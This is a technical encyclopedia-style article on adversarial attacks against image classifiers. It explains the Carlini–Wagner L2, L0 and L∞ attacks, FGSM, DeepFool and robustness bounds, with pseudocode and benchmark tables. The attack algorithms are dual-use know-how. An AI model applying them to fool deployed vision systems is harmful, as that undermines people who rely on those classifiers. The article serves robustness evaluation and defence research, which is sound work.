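# Carlini–Wagner attacks and the elastic net attack on neural networks

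## Adversarial examples and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so faintly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and the image classifier AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich".

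The Carlini–Wagner attacks are three algorithms that search for the smallest change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, hoping that designers of defences would use them as a benchmark. The elastic net attack, introduced in 2017, keeps their formulation and adds an L1 penalty, which favours changing few pixels. Defences still need such tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a decade in which attackers broke one proposed defence after another, and finds none that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

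### What the attacker works with

A classifier takes an input x and assigns it one of several labels. An image is given to the classifier as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the list has 784 entries. For Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the list has about 268,000 entries.

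The network passes these numbers through its layers and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves their order.

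Cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly the network does on a given class, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. In the example, it is 0.14 for the first class and 4.14 for the third. To lower the cross-entropy of the correct labels, training uses the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the cross-entropy changes as each parameter of the network increases. An attacker also uses a gradient, but holds the parameters fixed and takes it with respect to the pixels.

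Computing that gradient directly requires knowing the network's architecture and all its parameters. Carlini and Wagner assume throughout that the attacker has this knowledge, which makes their attacks white-box attacks. They defend the assumption by citing earlier work in which attackers who could only query a network trained a substitute, attacked it, and used the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

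A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label t, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. On ImageNet, an untargeted success can be uninteresting. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that the network may only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Carlini and Wagner study only targeted attacks. To get an untargeted result, one can run the targeted attack against each wrong label and keep the successful example closest to the original input.

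Some target labels are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures. For the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong labels. For the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong label and report the easiest and the hardest. On ImageNet, they use a sample of 100 targets instead of every wrong label. If a classifier already mislabels 20% of its images, the best-case attack needs no change on those images.

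### Four distances

δ is the change to the input x, δᵢ is the change to coordinate i, and x+δ is the altered input. Four measures of the size of δ are common.

- The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, and a pixel counts once if any of its three channels differs.
- The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
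- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + … + δₙ².
- The L∞ distance is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

These four measures can disagree greatly. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white is a change of size 1 by all four. Shifting each of the 784 pixels by a single grey level, 1/255, gives an L0 distance of 784 and an L1 distance of about 3.1, but an L2 distance of only 0.11 and an L∞ distance of 0.004. A viewer would probably notice the white speck and miss the uniform shift, which favors L2 and L∞ because they rate the shift as the smaller change. But the speck does not alter what the digit is, and L0 captures that. Carlini and Wagner do not say which measure is best, writing, "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

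Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue for L∞. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. But these small changes can add up. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. They think adversarial examples exist mainly because neural networks behave nearly linearly and images have many pixels.

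### The minimum-change problem

With a distance D chosen, and C(x) standing for the label the classifier gives x, the attacker's problem is:

minimise D(x, x+δ)
subject to C(x+δ) = t and x+δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel within the valid range. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form with the L2 distance. The condition on the label is hard to optimize directly because the label changes abruptly between classes and provides no useful gradient. Attacks therefore replace this condition with a smooth loss. Early work used cross-entropy, while Carlini and Wagner used a margin loss computed from the logits.

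A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε in advance and looks for any successful change within it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that the usual scores for the two are not directly comparable. Papers on minimum-norm attacks tend to report the mean or median distance, while papers on fixed-budget attacks report the attack success rate at ε, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the model outputs the label the attack needs.

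Minimum-norm results contain more information because they give a distance for each input, from which one can calculate the share of inputs that survive at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the robustness–perturbation curve. The curves of two networks can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. In the paper's comparison of 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied.

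### Two pixels and a linear classifier

A two-pixel example shows how the choice of distance affects which change counts as smallest. Both pixels start at 0.5, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes made to them. A linear classifier changes its label to t when 3δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1, and the logit of t is below that of the current label by 1 − (3δ₁ + δ₂). The first pixel has three times the influence of the second, and the box constraint lets each change by at most 0.5 in either direction.

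L1 adds the sizes of the two pixels' movements. Moving the first pixel has three times the effect of moving the second by the same amount, so the smallest change is (1/3, 0), which moves only the first pixel. L∞ counts only the larger movement, so the second pixel can move as far as the first without making the change any larger, and the smallest change is (0.25, 0.25).

L2 falls in between. It squares each movement, so the further a pixel has already moved, the more the next small step adds to the sum of squares. The smallest change therefore moves the second pixel a little too. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general solution for a linear classifier, which is the weights multiplied by the gap and divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is (3, 1) × 1/10, or (0.3, 0.1).

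The smallest L0 change alters only the first pixel. Changing only the second would require δ₂ = 1, which would take that pixel to 1.5, outside the box. Any δ₁ from 1/3 to 0.5 is equally good under L0, so the table also includes (0.5, 0).

| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1), smallest in L2 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.300 |
| (1/3, 0), smallest in L1 and L0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
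| (0.25, 0.25), smallest in L∞ | 2 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| (0.5, 0), also smallest in L0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Going from the first row of the table, (0.3, 0.1), to the second, (1/3, 0), lengthens the change by about 5% in L2 but leaves one pixel untouched. A budget also means little unless the distance is specified. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can fool this classifier under L∞ but not under L1 or L2.

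### The earlier attacks

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimised c·|δ| + loss(x+δ, t), where the loss is typically the cross-entropy of the target class, and searched for the value of the constant c that gave the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner later put their constant on the loss instead of the distance. Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients and keeps each variable within its bounds. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, because any local minimum would then be a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

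On MNIST, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Images with random noise of size 1 were hardly readable to a person, but still got the right label about half the time.

L-BFGS is slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted something cheap. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the cross-entropy of the correct label y, and the sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. The targeted version subtracts the gradient of the target's loss. This is a fixed-budget attack under L∞. In the two-pixel case, it moves both pixels up by ε, which fails at ε = 0.2 and succeeds at ε = 0.25, and no other change within the same L∞ budget does better. On a real network, the step is only a guess based on the slope at the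 starting point. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the fast method with L-BFGS on a small MNIST network. The fast method took 20 milliseconds per image and L-BFGS took more than four seconds, but the fast method's changes were four times as long as those of L-BFGS and, on average, as long as the image vector itself. The researchers measured length in L2, which puts a method designed for L∞ at a disadvantage. Their own method, DeepFool, applies the linear solution, recomputes the slope at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. It took 110 milliseconds per image, and its changes were slightly shorter than those of L-BFGS.

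Kurakin and colleagues kept the sign step and iterated it:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Clip returns each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The iterated attack moved each pixel by one grey level per step and took ten steps when ε was 8 grey levels. The attacks were tested against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single-step method halved the accuracy at even the smallest ε, but accuracy then barely fell further until ε reached 32 grey levels. The iterated attack aimed at the least likely class made the network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly, even at fairly small ε.

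### What an attack proves

An attack that succeeds at distance d gives an upper bound on the network's robustness at that input, because the smallest successful change cannot be larger than d. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that a failed attack proves nothing about robustness, since a better search might have succeeded at the same distance. The same paper notes that determining exactly whether a successful change exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time polynomial in their size.

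A lower bound requires a proof that no change below some size works. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove one in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, using the slopes of the network's outputs. Suppose the current label leads another class by g, and each unit of change can reduce that lead by at most L. Then no change smaller than g/L can eliminate the lead. In the two-pixel case, g is 1, and L is 3 for L1, √10 for L2 and 4 for L∞. The bounds are therefore 1/3, 0.316 and 0.25, which equal the sizes of the smallest changes that work.

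That agreement is specific to linear classifiers. A deep network's slope varies, so L has to account for the steepest slope in the region, and the proved bound is usually smaller than the distance that attacks find. Other methods of proof leave a gap too. On ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports proved bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances an attack had reached, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples.

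Proof tools have improved a lot since then, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) document in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each tool receives a network, a region of inputs and a time limit, and must either prove that the required property holds or produce a counterexample. The largest image classifier in the benchmarks has 138 million parameters, though some of its test cases let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are much smaller. Their proposers cut them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. For larger vision transformers, robustness estimates mostly have to come from attacks, and a weak attack will make the network look more robust than it is.

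## The Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises Euclidean distance

Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of the L2, L0 and L∞ distances. It helps to learn the L2 attack first, because the L0 attack runs it repeatedly and the L∞ attack reuses most of its parts. Like the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the L2 attack replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties, three ways of keeping pixels in range and three optimisers, and chose among them mostly by experiment.

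### Turning the condition into a penalty

In place of the condition C(x+δ) = t, Carlini and Wagner put a function f that is at most 0 exactly when the network outputs t, and that falls gradually on the way there. They then solve:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x+δ)
subject to x+δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 distance. The penalty constant c sets the weight of the misclassification against the size of the change. The f they settled on is the margin loss:

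f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the third class is the target. The largest other logit exceeds the target's by 4, so f is 4. If a change to the image brings the logits to 4, 2 and 3.5, f drops to 0.5. Once the third logit is the largest, this difference is negative, but the outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ.

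With κ = 0, f is 0 wherever the network outputs t, leaving only the distance term to minimise. So once the target class has the largest logit, the optimiser stops raising that logit and starts shrinking the change to the input.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the next largest. A lead of 5 makes the target e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the runner-up. A larger κ requires a larger change to the input. In the two-pixel example, where the label changes once 3δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1, κ = 0.5 requires 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.5, and the smallest change grows from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.15). Values of κ are not directly comparable across networks, because multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every label the same but turns a lead of 0.05 into a lead of 5.

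Cross-entropy has no comparable setting. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that, with two classes, the target's probability gets close to 1 once its logit leads by about 6. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit has a magnitude of 1 minus the target's probability, which is about 0.0025 at a lead of 6. The margin loss keeps its full slope until the lead reaches κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the smallest change, and raise it when they want adversarial examples that also fool a second network. They applied this second-network test to a defence called defensive distillation.

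For an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, again with a minimum of −κ.

The attack needs the network's logits, so Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, the repository with the attacks' code, tells users to supply the network without its softmax layer. Passing in probabilities by mistake gives a different loss, and attacks using that loss failed on more than half of the randomly chosen targets in the comparison below.

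### What the constant c does

With κ = 0, the two-pixel problem is:

minimise δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(1 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, 0)

Short of the boundary, raising the first pixel lowers the penalty at rate 3c and raising the second lowers it at rate c, while the squared distance grows at rates 2δ₁ and 2δ₂. These rates cancel for both pixels at δ = (1.5c, 0.5c), where 3δ₁ + δ₂ equals 5c. The attack fails for every c below 0.2. With c = 0.1, for example, the minimum is (0.15, 0.05), which is halfway to the boundary.

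At c = 0.2 the balance point reaches the boundary at (0.3, 0.1), the smallest successful change in L2. Raising c further, to 2 or 2,000, leaves the exact minimum there, because the penalty is flat beyond the boundary and the distance term pulls the change back, while short of the boundary the penalty now pushes outward more strongly than the distance term pulls back.

This depends on the corner in f, which falls to 0 without its slope shrinking and then stays at 0. If the penalty were f² instead, its slope would shrink towards 0 near the boundary, and the minimum would be at c/(1+10c) × (3, 1), which does not reach the boundary for any finite c.

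On a real network, a large c makes the result worse. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were longer. They explain that a large c makes the early steps greedy, so the steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest and the distance has almost no effect on them.

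The two-pixel case shows how that can happen even with a linear classifier. The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign therefore moves by about one step size per iteration, whatever the gradient's size. So the two pixels initially change at the same rate, although the first has three times the influence.

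With c = 0.2, the resistance on the second pixel cancels the push at δ₂ = 0.1, so that pixel stops there, apart from some overshoot, while the first continues to 0.3. With c = 100, the resistance is negligible next to the push, so both pixels keep changing and cross the boundary near (0.25, 0.25). The resulting change has length 0.354, compared with 0.316 for c = 0.2. Adam can still move along the boundary from there to (0.3, 0.1), but slowly, because the large gradients in its running average shrink its steps. On a real network the boundary bends, and a search that crosses it at a poor point may settle nearby.

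Carlini and Wagner therefore used the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In their tests, this came within 5% of the best result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The best result is the smallest change found over all the values of c they tried, and a smaller one may exist.

That smallest c can't be known in advance, because the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and networks, as noted in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, plotted the values that the attack selected on MNIST, a dataset of small grey digits. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold difference, and networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values.

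So the attack searches for c separately for each image. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, starts at 0.001, multiplies by 10 after each failure until an attack succeeds, and then bisects between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If every run found its exact minimum, the search in the two-pixel example would try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.184, using all nine runs allowed by default. The smallest successful value, 0.2125, is close to the true threshold. Bisection assumes that every c above the threshold works, which is true for the linear classifier but may not be for a network.

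Skipping the search for c saves a lot of time. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which describes a widely shared collection of attack code, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) call the attack slow and suggest fixing c to speed it up. Rony and colleagues tested a faster version on MNIST, using 100 steps and tuning one c and one step size for the whole dataset. It reached 86.9% of all targets, but only 31.7% when they counted just the hardest target for each image. The full search reached 100% on both measures.

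Some of that loss comes from the short run rather than the fixed c. Splitting the same 100 steps into four searches of 25 raised success to 96.1% and 69.9%, but the changes for the hardest targets were about twice as large (5.01) as with the full search (2.54).

### Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

Unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, Adam does not keep pixels in range by itself, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing the box constraint.

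Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel back into the range from 0 to 1. This can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipping moves the point without updating the momentum. Clipped gradient descent lets the variables leave this range and clips only inside the loss, computing f(min(max(x+δ, 0), 1)). This avoids the problem with momentum, but a pixel that has drifted well above 1 can get stuck because small changes to it no longer alter the clipped image. The derivative of f with respect to that pixel is then zero, even if bringing the pixel back into range would reduce the loss.

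The third method, and the one in the attack, is a change of variables. Each pixel becomes

x′ᵢ = (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2

and the optimiser works on w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel and the box constraint disappears from the problem.

The derivative of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ shrinks near the ends of the pixel range. It is (1 − tanh²(wᵢ))/2, which equals 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ). For a mid-grey pixel that is 0.5, for a pixel at 0.99 it is 0.02, and for a fully black or white pixel it is 0, with w infinite. Most pixels in MNIST digits are fully black or white. Carlini avoids infinite values of w by moving pixel values slightly towards grey before converting them, so that a white pixel starts at w ≈ 7.6. The derivative there is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, a millionth of its value at mid-grey.

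Adam makes up for much of this by scaling each coordinate's step according to the size of that coordinate's own gradients. But at the default step size of 0.01, a black pixel needs about 650 full-size steps to reach a grey level of 0.1. A run of 10,000 steps is long enough for that, but a run of 100 would need a larger step size. The elastic net attack drops the change of variables because it works poorly with an L1 penalty.

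### The algorithm

The pseudocode below follows Carlini's code, with the rounding step from the paper added at the end.

```
input: image x, target label t, logit function Z, confidence κ

w0   = arctanh(0.9999995 · (2x − 1))
c    = 0.001;  low = 0;  high = infinity
best = none

repeat 9 times:
    w = w0;  reset Adam;  success = false
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        m  = max{Z(x')_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x')_t
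        if m < −κ:
            success = true
            if x' is closer to x than best is:  best = x'
        loss = ‖x' − x‖² + c · max(m, −κ)
        w = Adam step on loss, with step size 0.01
    if success:  high = c
    else:        low  = c
    if high is finite:  c = (low + high) / 2
    else:               c = 10 · c

if best = none:  report failure
x' = best, with every pixel rounded to a multiple of 1/255
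while the network does not label x' as t:
    change one pixel value, chosen greedily
return x'
```

The attack returns the successful image closest to the original from any step of any run, rather than the point where the last run ended, because the minimum lies on the boundary and the iterates cross back and forth over it.

Carlini and Wagner compared Adam with plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster. In 92% of cases, it reached 95% of its final quality within 1,000 steps, though they ran it for 10,000 for completeness.

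The paper also describes restarts, which the code file leaves out. Gradient descent can end in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner run it again from several random points near the original image. They draw each point uniformly from a ball around the image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so these starting points are about as far from the image as that example, but in other directions.

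The last step exists because a stored image has only 256 levels per pixel. The optimiser treats pixels as continuous, and rounding its answer can undo the attack. The original image already uses these levels, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. The risk is therefore greater when the change is spread more thinly across the pixels. For the easiest targets on MNIST, the root-mean-square change per pixel works out at about 12 levels, and rounding hardly matters. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.8 of a level. On ImageNet, for the untargeted results, it is about 0.16 of a level, so plain rounding would erase most of the change.

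Earlier work mostly ignored the effect of rounding pixel values, which mattered little because the perturbations were larger. For example, a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels. Carlini and Wagner repair a rounded image by a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the network assigns the target label again. They report that this search never failed, and they count an attack as successful only if the network assigns the target label to the rounded image.

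### How short the changes are

Carlini and Wagner tested the L2 attack on small convolutional networks they had trained themselves, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on Inception v3, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. The attack produced the target label every time. DeepFool, the best earlier L2 attack, accepts any wrong label, so a fair comparison uses the Carlini–Wagner results for the easiest target label.

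| Mean L2 distance | Easiest target | Average case | Hardest target | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

On CIFAR-10 the attack could force even the hardest label with a smaller change than DeepFool needed for any wrong label at all.

However, the attack is slow. Carlini and Wagner reported that it was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, though it still took no more than a few minutes per image. Rony and colleagues ran the untargeted version with nine searches and counted about 21,000 gradient computations per ImageNet photograph. A thousand photographs took more than 35 hours on one graphics card. This is acceptable for attacking a single image but far too slow for adversarial training, which needs fresh adversarial examples at every training step.

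### Seven objectives and three box methods

The margin loss performed best of the seven candidates for f that Carlini and Wagner tested. They combined each candidate with all three box methods on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each instance, they searched over 20 values of c and ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value. The candidates ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

In the table, pₜ is the target's probability, pᵣ is the highest probability among the other classes, and zₜ and zᵣ are the corresponding logits. The superscript + replaces negative values with 0, and softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ) is a smooth approximation of this operation. Each cell gives the mean distortion over the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. All the results use the change of variables.

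| f as printed | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = −cross-entropy + 1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂ = (pᵣ − pₜ)⁺ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ = softplus(pᵣ − pₜ) − log 2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ = (0.5 − pₜ)⁺ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ = −log(2pₜ − 2) | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
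| f₆ = (zᵣ − zₜ)⁺ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇ = softplus(zᵣ − zₜ) − log 2 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

f₆ is the margin loss with κ = 0. It gave the smallest changes of the four that always succeeded, with f₇ and f₅ just behind.

The means for f₂, f₃ and f₄ in the last column are misleadingly low because they cover only the instances where the attack succeeded, about a fifth of the total and presumably the easy ones. In the column for the easiest target, where most attacks succeeded, these three objectives needed more than twice the distortion of f₆. Carlini and Wagner summarise the gap between the best and worst objectives as a factor of three. They also call cross-entropy the worst performer, but in their own figures it was the worst only among the objectives that always succeeded, with distortions 25 to 29% above those of f₆.

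Two of the formulas cannot be right as printed. Cross-entropy is small when the target is probable, so f₁, with its minus sign, is lowest when the target is least probable. Minimising it would drive the network away from t, so its sign must be reversed. In f₅, 2pₜ − 2 is never positive, because a probability is at most 1, and so it has no logarithm. The obvious correction is −log(2pₜ), which is at most 0 once the target's probability reaches one half. But this and the corrected f₁ both equal the cross-entropy minus a constant, so they have the same minimum. Since the two objectives gave different results, it is unclear exactly what the experiment used for f₅ or f₁.

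The distortions in this comparison are also larger than those in the attack's final results, where the MNIST means were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. This is probably because the comparison lists squared distances. The square roots of the f₆ figures are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to those means and to the mean lengths of 1.40, 1.95 and 2.54 that Rony and colleagues got when they reran the attack on the same architecture. If the distances are squared, cross-entropy's changes were only about 12 or 13% longer than those of f₆, and the factor of three becomes about 1.7.

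The box method mattered less than the objective, at least for the good objectives. These are the results for f₆, which succeeded every time with each of them:

| Box method, with f₆ | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipped descent | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projected descent | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

Clipped descent was clearly the worst, as expected from the stuck pixels. Projected descent did as well as the change of variables, and slightly better on random and hard targets, despite the concern about momentum. The tanh is therefore convenient but not necessary for the attack's strength.

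### Why cross-entropy came off worse

Carlini and Wagner explain the ranking through c. A fixed c is useful only if the loss term and the distance term stay in proportion along the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one. On the straight line between the two images, they found that the target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images. The target's probability therefore follows a logistic curve, which stays nearly flat for a long way and then suddenly becomes steep.

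Carlini and Wagner give the average gradient of the cross-entropy objective as 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. With c = 1, the squared-distance term balances a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ after a change of length 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the search stalls near its starting point. Moving further requires a c of about a million. Near the boundary, the gradient is half a million times larger, so the same c makes the objective far outweigh the distance term, and descent becomes greedy. No single value of c therefore suits the whole search. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average choice for f₄ was 10⁶.

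This account is convincing for f₄, because the slope of f₄ is the slope of the target's probability, but it has a flaw for cross-entropy. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) give the derivative of a class's cross-entropy with respect to each logit as pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for that class and 0 for every other. At the start of a targeted attack, the target's probability is near 0, so the derivative on its logit is near −1, its largest possible magnitude. By the time the target's probability reaches one half, the derivative has shrunk to −1/2, a twofold change rather than a half-million-fold one. An untargeted attack does start with a tiny gradient, because it works on the correct label, whose probability starts near 1.

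The comparison also supports this. With two classes, f₇ and the target's cross-entropy are the same function apart from a constant. With ten, before subtracting constants, they differ by at most log 9, about 2.2. Yet f₇ did almost as well as the margin loss. Just below their list, Carlini and Wagner describe the loss as the cross-entropy of the correct label, which would explain both the minus sign in f₁ and the tiny gradient. But such a loss would not steer the network towards a chosen label, and f₁ hit its target every time. So the size of the gradient explains why the objectives built on raw probabilities failed, but not why f₁ did worse than the margin loss.

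Unlike cross-entropy and f₇, the margin loss has a cut-off, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of c. In the two-pixel example, treated as a two-class problem, the minimum with cross-entropy is at (0.3, 0.1) when c is exactly 0.4. At c = 0.8 the minimum is at about (0.45, 0.15), which makes the change to the image 50% larger, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises, even after the label has flipped. Doubling c does not move the exact minimum of the margin loss. A search over 20 values of c can find the right setting for either loss, which may be why f₇ did so well. The cut-off should matter more when the search tries fewer values.

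The case against cross-entropy is stronger in untargeted attacks. Rony and colleagues note that its value starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. It also has no upper limit, so it can come to dominate the distance term.

Rounding error also hampers attacks based on cross-entropy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that before an untargeted attack succeeds, the most important part of the gradient carries the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. When the network is very confident, this factor is so small that 32-bit arithmetic loses it to rounding. The margin loss avoids this problem because it contains no exponentials. Defensive distillation produces such confident networks, which is why attacks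 based on cross-entropy fail on them.

Yu and colleagues also tested the two losses in the same attack, a 100-step iterated sign method with a fixed L∞ budget. This method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients don't weaken the attack until rounding corrupts them. They attacked 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. The margin loss left lower accuracy than cross-entropy on 12 of them, usually by one to three percentage points. On one network, cross-entropy left 79.1% of images correctly classified and the margin loss left 40.1%, so testing with cross-entropy alone would have made that network look about twice as robust as it was.

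The margin loss was, however, slightly weaker on all five MNIST networks, by 0.09 to 0.24 points, and on three of the CIFAR-10 networks, by up to one point. This could be because the margin loss uses only two logits, which Yu and colleagues suggest is a drawback.

### What the search cannot promise

In the two-pixel example the objective is convex, so a run that settles has found the smallest change. This is not guaranteed for a real network, but Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) proved a weaker result in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*. They consider a network of ReLUs, the L2 distance, κ = 0 and a large enough fixed c. They replace Adam and the tanh with plain gradient descent, using steps that shrink over time and clipping each result to the box. Under some further technical assumptions, the search converges to a stationary point, where no small move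 lowers the objective to first order.

If the attack succeeds, the search settles on the boundary between two classes. Inside the region where the network gives a wrong label, f is 0 and only the distance term is active, so a small step back towards the original image always lowers the objective. The search can therefore settle only at the boundary, where another step back would switch the penalty f on again.

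The proof does not show that this is the nearest part of the boundary, and Rottmann and colleagues state that in practice nobody can guarantee it. A ReLU network divides the space of images into many pieces and applies a different linear formula on each, so the boundary has many corners and folds. The search can stop at one part of the boundary when another is closer to the image, and it has no means of detecting this. Random restarts make finding the nearest part more likely but do not guarantee it, and later solvers did find smaller changes on some networks.

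## The Carlini–Wagner attacks that limit the number of changed pixels or the largest change

In the L2 attack, the distance term pulls every altered pixel back towards its original value. The L0 and L∞ distances do not do this for most pixels, so Carlini and Wagner could not use them directly in the same objective. Their L0 and L∞ attacks instead solve a series of easier problems, each starting from the previous solution.

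### The L0 attack

The L0 distance stays the same when the change to a pixel shrinks from 0.3 to 0.001, and drops by one only when the change reaches exactly 0. Its derivative is 0 wherever it exists, so gradient descent on the L0 distance cannot restore a pixel.

The L0 attack gets around this by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, works out which pixel contributes least to the misclassification, freezes that pixel at its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest:

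```
allowed = all pixels;  start = x;  best = none
repeat:
    run the L2 attack from start, changing only allowed pixels
    if it fails:  return best
    δ = the change it found;  best = x + δ
    g = gradient of the margin loss at x + δ
    i = the allowed pixel with the smallest |g_i · δ_i|
    remove i from allowed
    start = x + δ, with pixel i back at its original value
```

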